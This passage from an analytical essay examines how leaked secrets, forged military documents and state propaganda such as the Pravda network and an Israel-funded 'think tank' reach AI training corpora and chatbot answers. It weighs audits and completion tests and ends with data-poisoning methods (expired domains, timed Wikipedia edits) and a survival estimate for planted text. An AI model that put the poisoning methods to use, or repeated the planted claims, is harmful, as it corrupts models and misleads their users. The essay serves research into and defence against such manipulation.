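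The title overstates the evidence. Truffle Security scanned the raw archive, not the finished corpus of DeepSeek or any other developer. Many of the keys were in web page code, most of which text extraction removes. So the figure shows that the archive developers start from contains working secrets, but not how many of them reach a model.

Passwords are also unusually easy to count and to fix. Software can test a password by logging in with it, but no automatic test can determine whether a page about armour is a real secret. After the scan, Truffle Security and the companies that had issued the keys cancelled or replaced several thousand of them. This made every remaining copy of those keys harmless, whereas an army has no way to disable copies of a leaked tank manual.

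Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Investigating How Pre-training Data Leakage Affects Models’ Reproduction and Detection Capabilities*, examined the finished training data of six openly documented model families. On average, text containing personal information made up 75.1 per cent of the data by size, and copyrighted text made up 19.0 per cent. One person's name was enough for a text to count as containing personal information, so an ordinary news story about a president would be included.

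They then tested whether 25 models would reproduce such text. For each sampled text, GPT-4 wrote a prompt that asked for it, and the researchers counted the text as reproduced if the model assigned it a higher probability than a polite refusal. Models often did so even when the corpus contained little of that sort of material, while rarer leaks were harder to detect afterwards. This is a much weaker test than requiring a model to recite a document word for word. Only five of the 25 models were tuned to follow instructions, so many of the others may have assigned refusals a low probability whatever the alternative was.

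The study measured how much of the corpus was sensitive but not how often each text appeared, so it does not show whether ten copies of a leaked manual are worse than one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since models in their work learned to reproduce fictional documents after enough repetition. This suggests that a model is more likely to reproduce a diplomatic cable copied across many websites than a manual that moderators deleted within a day. Deduplicating the training data would narrow the difference.

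Neither Leon nor Kaneko and Baldwin counted WikiLeaks text or secrecy markings, so their figures don't show how much leaked government material these corpora hold. Researchers have deliberately used leaked cables to train programs that sort text by secrecy. Bass and colleagues describe data sets that Alzhrani and others built in 2016 from WikiLeaks cables sent by the American embassies in Baghdad, London, Berlin and Damascus. These contained 21,718 unclassified paragraphs and 9,291 secret ones. About 70 per cent of the paragraphs were unclassified, so a developer that deleted whole cables would lose mostly harmless text.

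Bass and colleagues avoided leaks in their data set, DISC, by using declassified records of American foreign policy. Those records still carry old secrecy stamps, as do news photographs, training slides and forgeries. A search of a corpus for the word "SECRET" would return these materials without separating them from genuine leaks. It would also miss stamps that text-recognition software had misread. In one DISC record, a memo about arms for Iran, the software garbled a phrase that was evidently "embargoed materiel", and an automatic spelling corrector changed it to "emerged nature".

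## The disputed Indian defence research leak of 2026

In July 2026 someone offered to sell 31 gigabytes of files from India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government agency that develops missiles and other weapons. The defence ministry replied that the files were old and mostly unclassified, and that sellers had doctored documents to make them look secret. Investigators exposed the altered casualty slide of 2023 by finding an earlier copy. News reports about the DRDO files mention no such copy, so outsiders have had to rely on the competing claims of the seller and the ministry.

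### The offer, the warning and the reply

The listing appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities. Alibi Global Threat Intelligence Group, a security company in Thiruvananthapuram, India, reported it, according to Onmanorama's *DRDO denies TVM firm's report on 31 GB data sale* (2026). The seller wanted $8,000 and promised more data on payment. Samples had been online for two weeks and included the signatures and seals of senior scientists, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *DRDO documents put up for sale for $8,000, claims cyber intelligence group* (2026).

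The Week's *Data breach at DRDO?* (2026) reported on 27 July that India's intelligence agencies had flagged the suspected breach on 25 July. The samples carried dates from 2020, and investigators did not yet know when the files had been taken. A senior intelligence official told the magazine that the files might come from an old breach, because criminals who steal data for ransom often release it in stages.

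The ministry replied on 28 July, and the fullest version of its reply is in NDTV's *"Incorrect, Unverified": DRDO Denies Reports Of Data Breach*. Officials said they had found no evidence of an active attack, an intrusion into the network or an ongoing theft of data. They said most of the files were unclassified, some came from a breach between 2020 and 2022, and all were outdated and had since gone through several revisions. According to the officials, several sellers were offering the same data and had "deliberately fabricated" documents to make them look recent and confidential, cause panic and raise the price.

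This reply does not deny that someone stole files from DRDO. The words "active" and "ongoing" leave room for an earlier theft, which the officials themselves mentioned. A document also can't easily be both an outdated version of a real design and a pure invention. The reply makes most sense if the sellers had genuine old files and changed the dates or secrecy markings on some of them. That would be the reverse of the Challenger case, in which a War Thunder player made a classified manual look officially released. But the samples that The Week described still carried dates from 2020, which is odd if the sellers wanted them to look recent. The ministry may have been referring to other files.

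### What an outsider can check

| Claim | Made by | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone offered 31 GB for $8,000 | Security company | Yes, from the listing |
| The samples carry dates from 2020 | The Week | Yes, but dates are easy to change |
| The seller has all 31 GB | Seller | Only by buying the files |
| Several sellers offer the same data | Ministry | In part, by comparing their samples |
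| Some files come from a breach in 2020–2022 | Ministry | Only with a copy from that time |
| Most files are unclassified | Ministry | No |
| Sellers fabricated documents | Ministry | Only with the originals, or proof that none exist |
| No attack is under way | Ministry | No |

The ministry had reasons to play down the leak whether or not its account was true. A new theft of secret designs would embarrass DRDO, and confirming that a particular file was genuine would help foreign governments. Casting doubt on the files also lowers their price. The seller wanted buyers to believe that everything was secret and new, and a security company gets publicity from discovering a serious breach.

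The low price may mean that the seller knew the files were worth little, but someone who can sell the same files many times can also afford to charge less for each copy. S2W's *Weekly Darkweb* (2026), a security company's bulletin, describes another seller who asked $4,000 on 28 July for about 2.5 gigabytes of Indian Air Force data, roughly six times as much per gigabyte. Nobody has publicly verified those files either.

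In a similar case in March 2025, both sides were partly right. A hacking group called Babuk Locker 2.0 claimed to have taken 20 terabytes of data from DRDO, according to ThePrint's *Defence ministry data accessed by hackers for sale on dark web*. The group released 753 megabytes, less than 0.01 per cent of that. Officials called the claim much exaggerated and said a review of the files showed no intrusion into government systems. They thought the files came from an internet-connected computer belonging to a former senior official in the department of defence production. Athenian Tech, the security company that first reported the leak, agreed, but stressed that a breach had taken place. The files were at least four years old and included a "secret" document dated December 2020.

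Officials could therefore truthfully deny that anyone had broken into the ministry's network, even though a secret document was circulating. The 2026 denial may be accurate in the same narrow sense. The 2025 files and the 2026 samples date from about the same time, so they may overlap. A security company that kept the earlier release could compare the two.

The best-supported part of the ministry's account is that the files are old, because the dates on the samples fit this claim and an intelligence official had suggested an old breach before the ministry replied. Only the ministry's own statement supports its claim that most of the files were unclassified. Fabrication is plausible, given how much sellers gain from it, but the news reports do not identify any document that the ministry showed to be fake.

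### How genuine files lend credibility to false ones

If the ministry is right, the DRDO files are a mixed leak, in which genuine documents circulate with altered or invented ones. Suppose the altered patrol-boat memo is in a batch with 99 genuine documents. A journalist who checks ten of the hundred at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding only genuine ones, and would then reasonably trust the rest.

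The best-documented precedent began in October 2016, when David Satter, an American journalist whom Russia had expelled, typed his password into a fake Google sign-in page. Somebody logged in to his email account shortly afterwards. On 22 October CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacker group, published some of his documents on its blog. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, compares the published versions with the originals, which Satter provided.

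Several of the published documents showed no sign of tampering. The exception was Satter's report on a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. His original listed 14 articles from the project, all by Radio Liberty, but CyberBerkut's version listed 24. Whoever altered it also removed references to the station, including a note about one of its translators, so that a single broadcaster's project looked like a secret campaign to pay for articles in many outlets. The changes repeatedly emphasised the work of Alexei Navalny, a prominent opponent of President Vladimir Putin. Russian state media then presented the document as evidence of a CIA-backed plot to start a revolution.

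Almost all the added articles were real, so a fact-checker who looked them up one at a time might have concluded that the list was sound. The claim that they all belonged to one foreign-funded project was false, but only someone with the original list could see that. Software that splits a document into separate statements and checks each against the web could make the same mistake.

One addition referred to an article that had not yet been published. The researchers saw this as strong evidence that the forgers knew about the article in advance, perhaps from spying on other people. But they could not establish how the document got from Satter's inbox to the blog, or conclusively link the operation to a particular Russian agency. CyberBerkut had posted the pages as screenshots, which lack the file metadata that might have helped.

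Citizen Lab found similar changes in documents stolen earlier from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker that helps fund the laboratory. CyberBerkut had published these documents too, including a budget and a proposed strategy. John Scott-Railton, one of the researchers, said in a Munk School announcement that such leaks "plant fakes in a forest of facts". SC Media reported that the researchers thought the best-known case was probably the 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France.

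A victim who admits that most of a leak is genuine will find it hard to disown the rest. Schneier argued in *How Long Until Hackers Start Faking Leaked Documents?* that nobody would believe a victim who called everything accurate except one email, and that the victim could not prove that the email was fake. Satter was able to prove tampering, but only because he still had the original and let outsiders examine it.

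A defence ministry that published a secret original to expose a doctored copy would complete the leak itself. The Indian ministry's position looks easier, because it called most of the files unclassified and all of them outdated, so it could publish one original beside the doctored copy. It may have good reasons not to, since unclassified documents can still be restricted, as several War Thunder cases showed. But Onmanorama quotes DRDO as calling the claims about the leak "unverifiable", which is odd because DRDO is the organisation best placed to have the originals.

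### A genuine recording that may have been edited

Germany faced a related problem in 2024. On 1 March, Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the Russian state broadcaster RT, released a 38-minute recording of four German air force officers discussing the possible supply of Taurus cruise missiles to Ukraine. The officers had spoken by web conference on 19 February. One had joined from a hotel in Singapore, and German investigators later identified his connection as the weak point. The government confirmed that the conversation was real but said it could not rule out edits to the recording.

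That answer separates whether the call took place from whether the recording was edited, two questions that a label such as "authentic" would merge. The officers could recognise their own voices and the general course of the discussion, but would find it much harder to notice a missing sentence or a small cut, especially if nobody on the German side had recorded the call.

Journalists and translators introduced errors of their own. The officers used the English word "reachback", which here meant support from staff who remain in Britain. Some English-language reports turned this into armoured vehicles called Ridgebacks. The officers' "QC", short for quality control, became Audi Q7 cars. German news outlets then translated some of the mistakes back into German, the language of the original conversation.

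A text corpus could include false statements about the conversation even if Russia had released the recording unedited, because the corpus would contain transcripts and translations instead of the audio.

### Forged orders that needed no theft

Whoever altered Satter's report needed a stolen document and had to edit it carefully enough to fit the rest of the leak. In 2026, several people simply made up a letter instead. Nobody has measured how much money or work went into these forgeries, but they required little more than an image and a social media account.

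In June a letter about preparations for "Operation Sindoor 2.0" circulated under the name of India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh. The original Operation Sindoor was India's military campaign against Pakistan in May 2025. The Indian government's fact-checking unit declared the letter fake because neither the defence secretary nor his ministry had issued it, according to Prokerala's *PIB Fact Check debunks fake 'Operation Sindoor 2.0' letter* (2026). The unit did not point to any flaw in the letter itself. Readers therefore had to rely on the denial, although the ministry was well placed to know whether it had issued the letter.

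On 31 August an account on X posted a letter in which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared to order a former soldier to deploy to Ukraine. Lead Stories' *Image Does NOT Show Real U.K. PM Andy Burnham's Order* (2026) found that the letter probably came from a self-described satire account. Its reference number was in the format of a freedom-of-information request from 2024, two years before Burnham took office. The operation it named trains Ukrainian soldiers and does not send British veterans to fight. The letter also advised recipients to prepare by watching war films and the comedy *Private Benjamin*, so the author was probably not trying to fool careful readers. However, a screenshot of the letter can easily circulate without the name of the account that posted it.

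A document announcing that the Indian Army had removed Lieutenant General Balbir Singh from command of its 15th Corps circulated around the start of October. *Fake Document Claiming Army Commanders Removal Debunked* (Chouhan, 2026) reports that the army said there was no such order and pointed to errors in the document's language and format. Several accounts, some of which the army linked to Pakistan, had posted identical messages between 9:22 and 11:22 one evening. Fact-checkers also concluded that the document was AI-generated, but Chouhan does not explain how they could tell. Errors in language and format are weak evidence of AI generation, because people make them too.

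A forged letter from 2025 about alleged failures in missile components bore the name of a supposed DRDO scientist, A. S. Kumar, but the government's fact-checkers found that no such scientist worked at the laboratory concerned, according to Jammu Links News' *PIB Fact Checker debunks fake DRDO letter*. Another forgery from that year, supposedly a letter from India's defence minister, was marked "Personal Confidential", according to Lokmat Times' *PIB debunks letter attributed to Defence Minister*. The marking gave readers a reason to think they were seeing something private and made the lack of any official announcement seem natural.

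A more careful forger could avoid most of these giveaways. Looking up a real scientist's name or a plausible reference number takes minutes, and current language models make few grammatical errors. With a well-made forgery, readers would have only the supposed author's denial to go on, as with the Sindoor letter, unless the authority digitally signed its real orders.

If somebody typed out the letter from an image for a text corpus, the wrong reference number and the invented scientist would remain, but the layout errors would disappear. The burst of identical posts would be visible only if the corpus kept each post's time and account name, and deduplication would probably remove the suspicious repetition.

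### What the corpus would contain

A small, unsystematic sample of fourteen English-language pages about the DRDO listing gives a rough idea of what a crawler might collect. Five of the pages include the claim but not the ministry's reply: the first reports by The Week and Kerala Kaumudi, two automated reposts (Rankiteo's *Data breach at DRDO?* (2026) and ThreatCluster's *Keralakaumudi DRDO Data Breach*), and an AI-written fact-check by the website Lenz.

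The other nine include the reply, but six of them rely on text from two news agencies, PTI and IANS. NDTV and ThePrint ran the PTI story, which Deccan Chronicle also published as *Dark Web Listing Sparks DRDO Data Breach Claims; Officials Respond* (2026) and Waje (2026) used as the basis for *DRDO's unclassified data leaked, of 2020-22 vintage*. Free Press Journal's *'Outdated & Unclassified': Defence Ministry Rejects DRDO Cyberattack Claims* and Prokerala's *Defence ministry denies reports of cybersecurity breach at DRDO* (2026) use the IANS text. Onmanorama wrote its own account, and so did The Week in *'No sensitive DRDO info was leaked'* (2026) and Teiss in *India's defence ministry says no evidence of active cyberattack*.

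Before deduplication, 64 per cent of the pages include the denial. Deduplication would probably cut the four PTI versions to one and the two IANS versions to one, leaving five pages with the denial. The five pages without it would probably all remain, because each is worded differently. The share with the denial would fall to 50 per cent, but every page would contain the claim, since a denial has to mention what it denies. Deduplication removes most copies of an official statement because news outlets repeat it faithfully, but it misses copies of a claim that automated sites have reworded.

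Even the surviving denials vary. The PTI story quotes officials as saying that "most" of the data was unclassified, but Onmanorama leaves out that qualification. Waje's headline presents the leak as fact, while NDTV's headline over much the same text presents it as a false report, and deduplication could keep either article.

A retrieval system could also favour the claim if a user searched for the 31 gigabytes or the $8,000. Neither the PTI report of the denial, as NDTV ran it, nor the IANS report mentions those figures, so the search would be more likely to return pages that made the claim. The Teiss article would serve that user better because it puts the offer, the intelligence warnings and the ministry's reply on one page.

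Lenz dates the listing to 11 July, so a crawl during the following two weeks could have collected the claim but not the denial, which the ministry had not yet issued. Lenz's own page also lacks the denial, perhaps because the site published it before the ministry replied. The page rates the statement that someone was offering "allegedly exfiltrated" data for sale as "Mostly True". That is a reasonable rating of whether the offer existed, and the page warns that the reports may all go back to one post, but a short summary could easily turn the rating into a verdict on the leak itself. Lenz also supplies the rating in a machine-readable form that it advertises as recognised by "Google and AI crawlers". One of the page's 21 sources is "LLM Background Knowledge", meaning what a language model had already learned, so a new model trained on the page would be learning partly from an earlier model's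 output.

The balance is probably different for the forged letters, which spread mainly as images on social media. Since text extraction drops images, the corpus would contain mostly articles that call the letters fake. But some of those articles put the forgery into text for the first time. Lead Stories typed out the whole British letter, and Citizen Lab printed the full altered version of Satter's report in an appendix. Readers need the full text to judge the evidence, but a retrieval system could copy it without the explanation, as it could with Atienza's fact-check. Prokerala's article on the Sindoor letter is less risky because it quotes only the subject line.

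## The Pravda network in web archives and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for truth. It publishes an enormous amount of plain text, which a crawler can collect, whereas the forged orders of 2026 spread mainly as images. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites under the name Portal Kombat, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) put the number at about 150. The operators keep adding domains, so any count soon goes out of date.

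The sites only republish and translate claims from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other propaganda outlets. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Many of the claims are about military matters, such as NATO forces in Ukraine or American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. An analyst could find one of them in a chatbot's answer, with no document to inspect.

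### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network intends to do this.

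The evidence for it is indirect. Sadeghi says the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, more than almost anyone could read. The English-language site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes the whole domain easy to copy. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

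But ordinary news sites also publish such lists so that they appear in search results. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that Pravda's operators shared it. He also had reason to impress the officials he was speaking to. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

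The network may also have a simpler purpose. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) suggests that Pravda sites offer a way around restrictions on Russian state outlets, several of which the European Union has banned. Wikipedia contributors steadily cited the sites. Because developers use Wikipedia heavily in training, these citations give the network's claims another route into training data, whatever the operators intended.

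### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

For an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site. The entire archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site itself was growing even faster. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

Given these dates, few current models can have trained on many of the English pages before 2025. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, so it can't contain much from this site. JoyAI-LLM Flash's web data runs to October 2025 and could contain much more, depending on what its developers filtered out.

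Forty thousand pages is also a small part of the archive. A single crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if all the Pravda pages were in one crawl, they would make up only one page in 50,000. DFRLab acknowledges that the share is tiny but predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew later models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less text. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The prediction is plausible for obscure subjects, but the audit did not test it. The count also doesn't account for developers' filtering, and deduplication would remove many of the pages because the network mostly republishes existing material.

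At least one developer has deliberately removed the network from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes blocking Pravda's domains and outlets under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law punishes dissent, such as the war in Ukraine. The team believes nobody had done this for a language model before. It warns that such strict filtering may also remove ordinary public discussion, and it has not tested whether the finished model repeats less propaganda.

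### What an older model could recite

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda in the archive had reached a model. It used the usual check for memorisation, a completion test, which gives the model the opening sentence of a known article to see how the model continues it. DFRLab ran the test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, which would hide what it had memorised.

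Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model had memorised the network's articles. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole text, word for word |
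| Reliable Russian News, a website of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| News pages from the Glassbridge network | Empty shells | Nothing |
| A Chinese broadcaster's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost the whole text, word for word |

The RT article advanced the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Glassbridge's pages load their text by script, which accidentally kept its articles out of the archive. The press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and the one in the table promoted a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War.

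A nearly perfect recitation is strong evidence that a model trained on a text, but it does not show which site the text came from. The press release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned it from there. DFRLab thinks the 17 copies probably explain the RT result, but a pipeline like Olmo 3's would have reduced them to one. Either Meta kept several copies or other websites had republished the article.

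A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The TildeOpen team ran a larger test on 965 documents that its model was known to have trained on, giving it the first half of each and comparing its continuation with the second half. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the original, and 36 of those were translations or computer code, which are easier to predict. A completion test would therefore have missed about 95 per cent of the documents. Llama is more than ten times as large and may memorise more, but its failure to complete a document would still not show that the document was absent from its training data.

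So Llama's failure to recite Reliable Russian News does not establish that Meta had filtered the site out. Llama could also have learned the site's claims without memorising its sentences, as models did with the invented events in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' work. This test is not enough to support DFRLab's conclusion that Doppelgänger has "made little progress in compromising LLMs". DFRLab also doesn't report how many articles it tried, or how well Llama completed articles published after its training ended, which would show how much a model can guess of text it hasn't seen.

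There is better evidence from China that state media reaches models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for runs of five words shared between media scripted or curated by the Chinese state and CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. This supports part of DFRLab's argument, since text that is rare in a whole corpus can be common on one subject.

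In their completion test, commercial models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from state media, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the general web. The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, a smaller model, extra pretraining on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

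These results may not apply to Pravda. State-controlled media makes up a large share of Chinese text, whereas 40,000 English pages compete with a vast amount of other English text. The researchers also measured how favourable the answers were to a government, not whether a model repeated a particular false report.

### Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot with web search can find and repeat a Pravda article that was not in its training data. Most of the evidence about chatbots and Russian claims comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. Its tests show what a chatbot answered, but usually not whether the claim came from the chatbot's training data or from a page it found by searching. A citation suggests that the claim came from a search, though chatbots sometimes cite pages that contradict their answers.

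After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's defence command told NewsGuard that it employed several people with that common name, but that none was an F-16 instructor or had any connection to the story. Sadeghi reports that chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the claim. An analyst would have good reason to ask about it, because if true, it would have meant that a soldier from a NATO country had died on Ukrainian soil.

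In March 2025 Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 per cent of their answers. By May, blocking the network's domains had stopped some of the chatbots from citing Pravda sites, but they still repeated the same kinds of claims from other Russian propaganda sources.

For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers examined 2,183 search results in nine languages, all for queries about twenty recurring Kremlin narratives, and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of known propaganda domains missed most of these 388, because many came from mainstream sites. Some of the narratives are matters of opinion, so a page that supports one isn't necessarily false.

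NewsGuard's later audits also found many failures. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used ten claims on topics in the news and was not limited to Russian propaganda.

NewsGuard then tested the free version of Claude on 20 Russian and Iranian claims that had circulated between January and April. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports a sharp increase from seven earlier audits, in which Claude had cited Russian state-linked sources in 4 per cent of comparable prompts. One of the claims, which eleven Pravda sites had spread, was that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing a river to avoid the draft.

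### The data void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues think most of these citations have little to do with grooming. They blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable text that false text dominates search results. A chatbot searching for such a subject uses whatever it finds.

On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, ten described the reports as conflicting, and only one warned that Pravda was known for spreading disinformation.

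Three of the questions were about widely covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and no answer to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in answers to questions about obscure details. The researchers argue that if Pravda had influenced the models in general, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

The pattern is clear but rests on very few cases. Each chatbot answered each question eight times. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight answers to three questions and in four answers to a fourth, and Grok cited it in six answers to one question. All the citations therefore came from five of the 52 chatbot-question pairs. The results may reflect Copilot's search engine more than chatbots in general.

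Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda, so most of the errors need another explanation. Gemini may have relied on other websites or on its training, or it may have made the answers up. The researchers could not rule out that chatbots had invented some answers, but they thought this unlikely because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

The design also favours the data void explanation to some extent. The researchers wrote five of their questions to match stories that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, so a search was unlikely to find much else. The chatbots could also search the web, so the test provides little evidence about whether Pravda articles have affected models through training.

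A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either. Nobody had written about Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish F-16 instructor, before January 2025. Whoever invents an event also creates the gap in reliable coverage and can fill it before anyone publishes a denial. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does so deliberately, because its sites republish everything, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly. That is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but a network that republishes everything will still fill many gaps.

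### How the choice of questions changes the result

The tests that found failure rates of 33 and 5 per cent were only weeks apart, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose and scored their questions. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a third set of results, from an experiment run with NewsGuard in July.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
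| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of test | Early 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Claims | False claims spread by Pravda | Five claims taken from NewsGuard's test, five obscure ones and three well-known ones | 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran |
| Wording | Written as different kinds of user | Yes-or-no questions | One neutral and one leading question per claim |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
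| Answers that failed | 33% | 5% | About 25% |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise the NewsGuard report for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own average is lower because it includes well-known claims that journalists had already debunked. They also asked directly whether each claim was true, which invites a chatbot to check. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users receive false answers. But defence analysts often ask about minor strikes, obscure units and named officers, so NewsGuard's niche questions are more like the ones they ask than the ones most people ask.

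NPR asked both neutral and leading questions. A neutral question might ask whether an event had happened, while one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots corrected that premise. Overall, they debunked the false claims about three quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes both muddled answers and complete failures. Meta's chatbot, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

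NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots did better than the search engines by these measures, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative.

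The result is encouraging, but it does not show that chatbots have improved since 2025, because the claims, wording, chatbots and scoring all changed. It partly fits the data void explanation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that once fact-checks enter the training data, they may greatly improve models' answers.

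### A think tank that publishes for chatbots

Like Russia, Israel has contractors who publish text with chatbots in mind. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that the American advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli government money. Politico reported on it first. In August 2026 the site published 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel has a policy of starvation in Gaza.

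There is better evidence of intent for Piro than for Pravda, because Piro has registered as a foreign agent and filed documents with the US justice department. Piro advertises a service that shapes how chatbots describe its clients. A contract for another American firm in the same campaign calls for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". 404 Media also found a file on the site that helps AI systems read the site. The Guardian traced the original version to Res, a platform that sells businesses a way to get cited by chatbots. Piro's co-founder says the firm's job was to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation about Israel.

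The evidence of an effect is much weaker. 404 Media reports no test of a chatbot. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity referred to the institute's reports when asked about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza*. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT for the institute's new research, the answer linked to four reports but included a warning about controversy over who funded them. The question named the institute, so the answer shows only that ChatGPT could find the site. Neither test established how often the reports appear in chatbot answers or whether they change the conclusions in those answers.

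There is no evidence yet that any model has been trained on the reports, which went online after Common Crawl's July crawl had closed. Seven older sites from the same campaign, run by the firm Clock Tower X, appeared 294 times in that crawl's index. The Guardian treats this as the start of a route into commercial models, but a site's presence in the archive does not establish that it was used in training. The same is true of the Pravda sites.

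A filter for false statements might remove little from the Hanover reports, which cite real sources such as the World Bank and Amnesty International. Their slant comes from selection and framing. One study of antisemitic Facebook comments appears 454 times across 88 reports, including some about land registration. Every page carries a foreign-agent disclosure in its footer, but text extraction often drops footers, and deduplication can remove passages that recur across pages. A model could therefore train on the reports without the notice of who paid for them.

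## Measuring how much planted text survives data filtering

The counts of Pravda and Clock Tower X pages cover the archive before any developer filters it. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating the probability that text on a web page ends up in a finished corpus. They estimated this probability for short comments that strangers leave on other people's web pages, a much simpler case than a leaked manual.

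### Earlier attacks on known sources

Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this in practice.

The first attack used expired domains. The makers of some large image collections publish only a list of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, a stranger can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular collections. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each of the ten collections they studied.

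The second way used Wikipedia. Its editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before the software reached an article would stay in the snapshot even after editors removed it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a data set of this size. They proposed publishing a fingerprint of every file so that downloaders could detect a swapped picture. They also proposed taking snapshots in random order or after a delay. The maintainers of six of the ten collections adopted the fingerprints.

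Both attacks depend on knowing what a developer will collect. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's data. Carlini's team did not track whether altered text survived the filters applied after collection.

### The odds for a web comment

HalfLife covers the rest of the web, where an attacker cannot know which pages a developer will use. It multiplies three chances:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text captured) × P(text passes the filters)

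The second and third are conditional, so each applies only to text that got through the steps before it.

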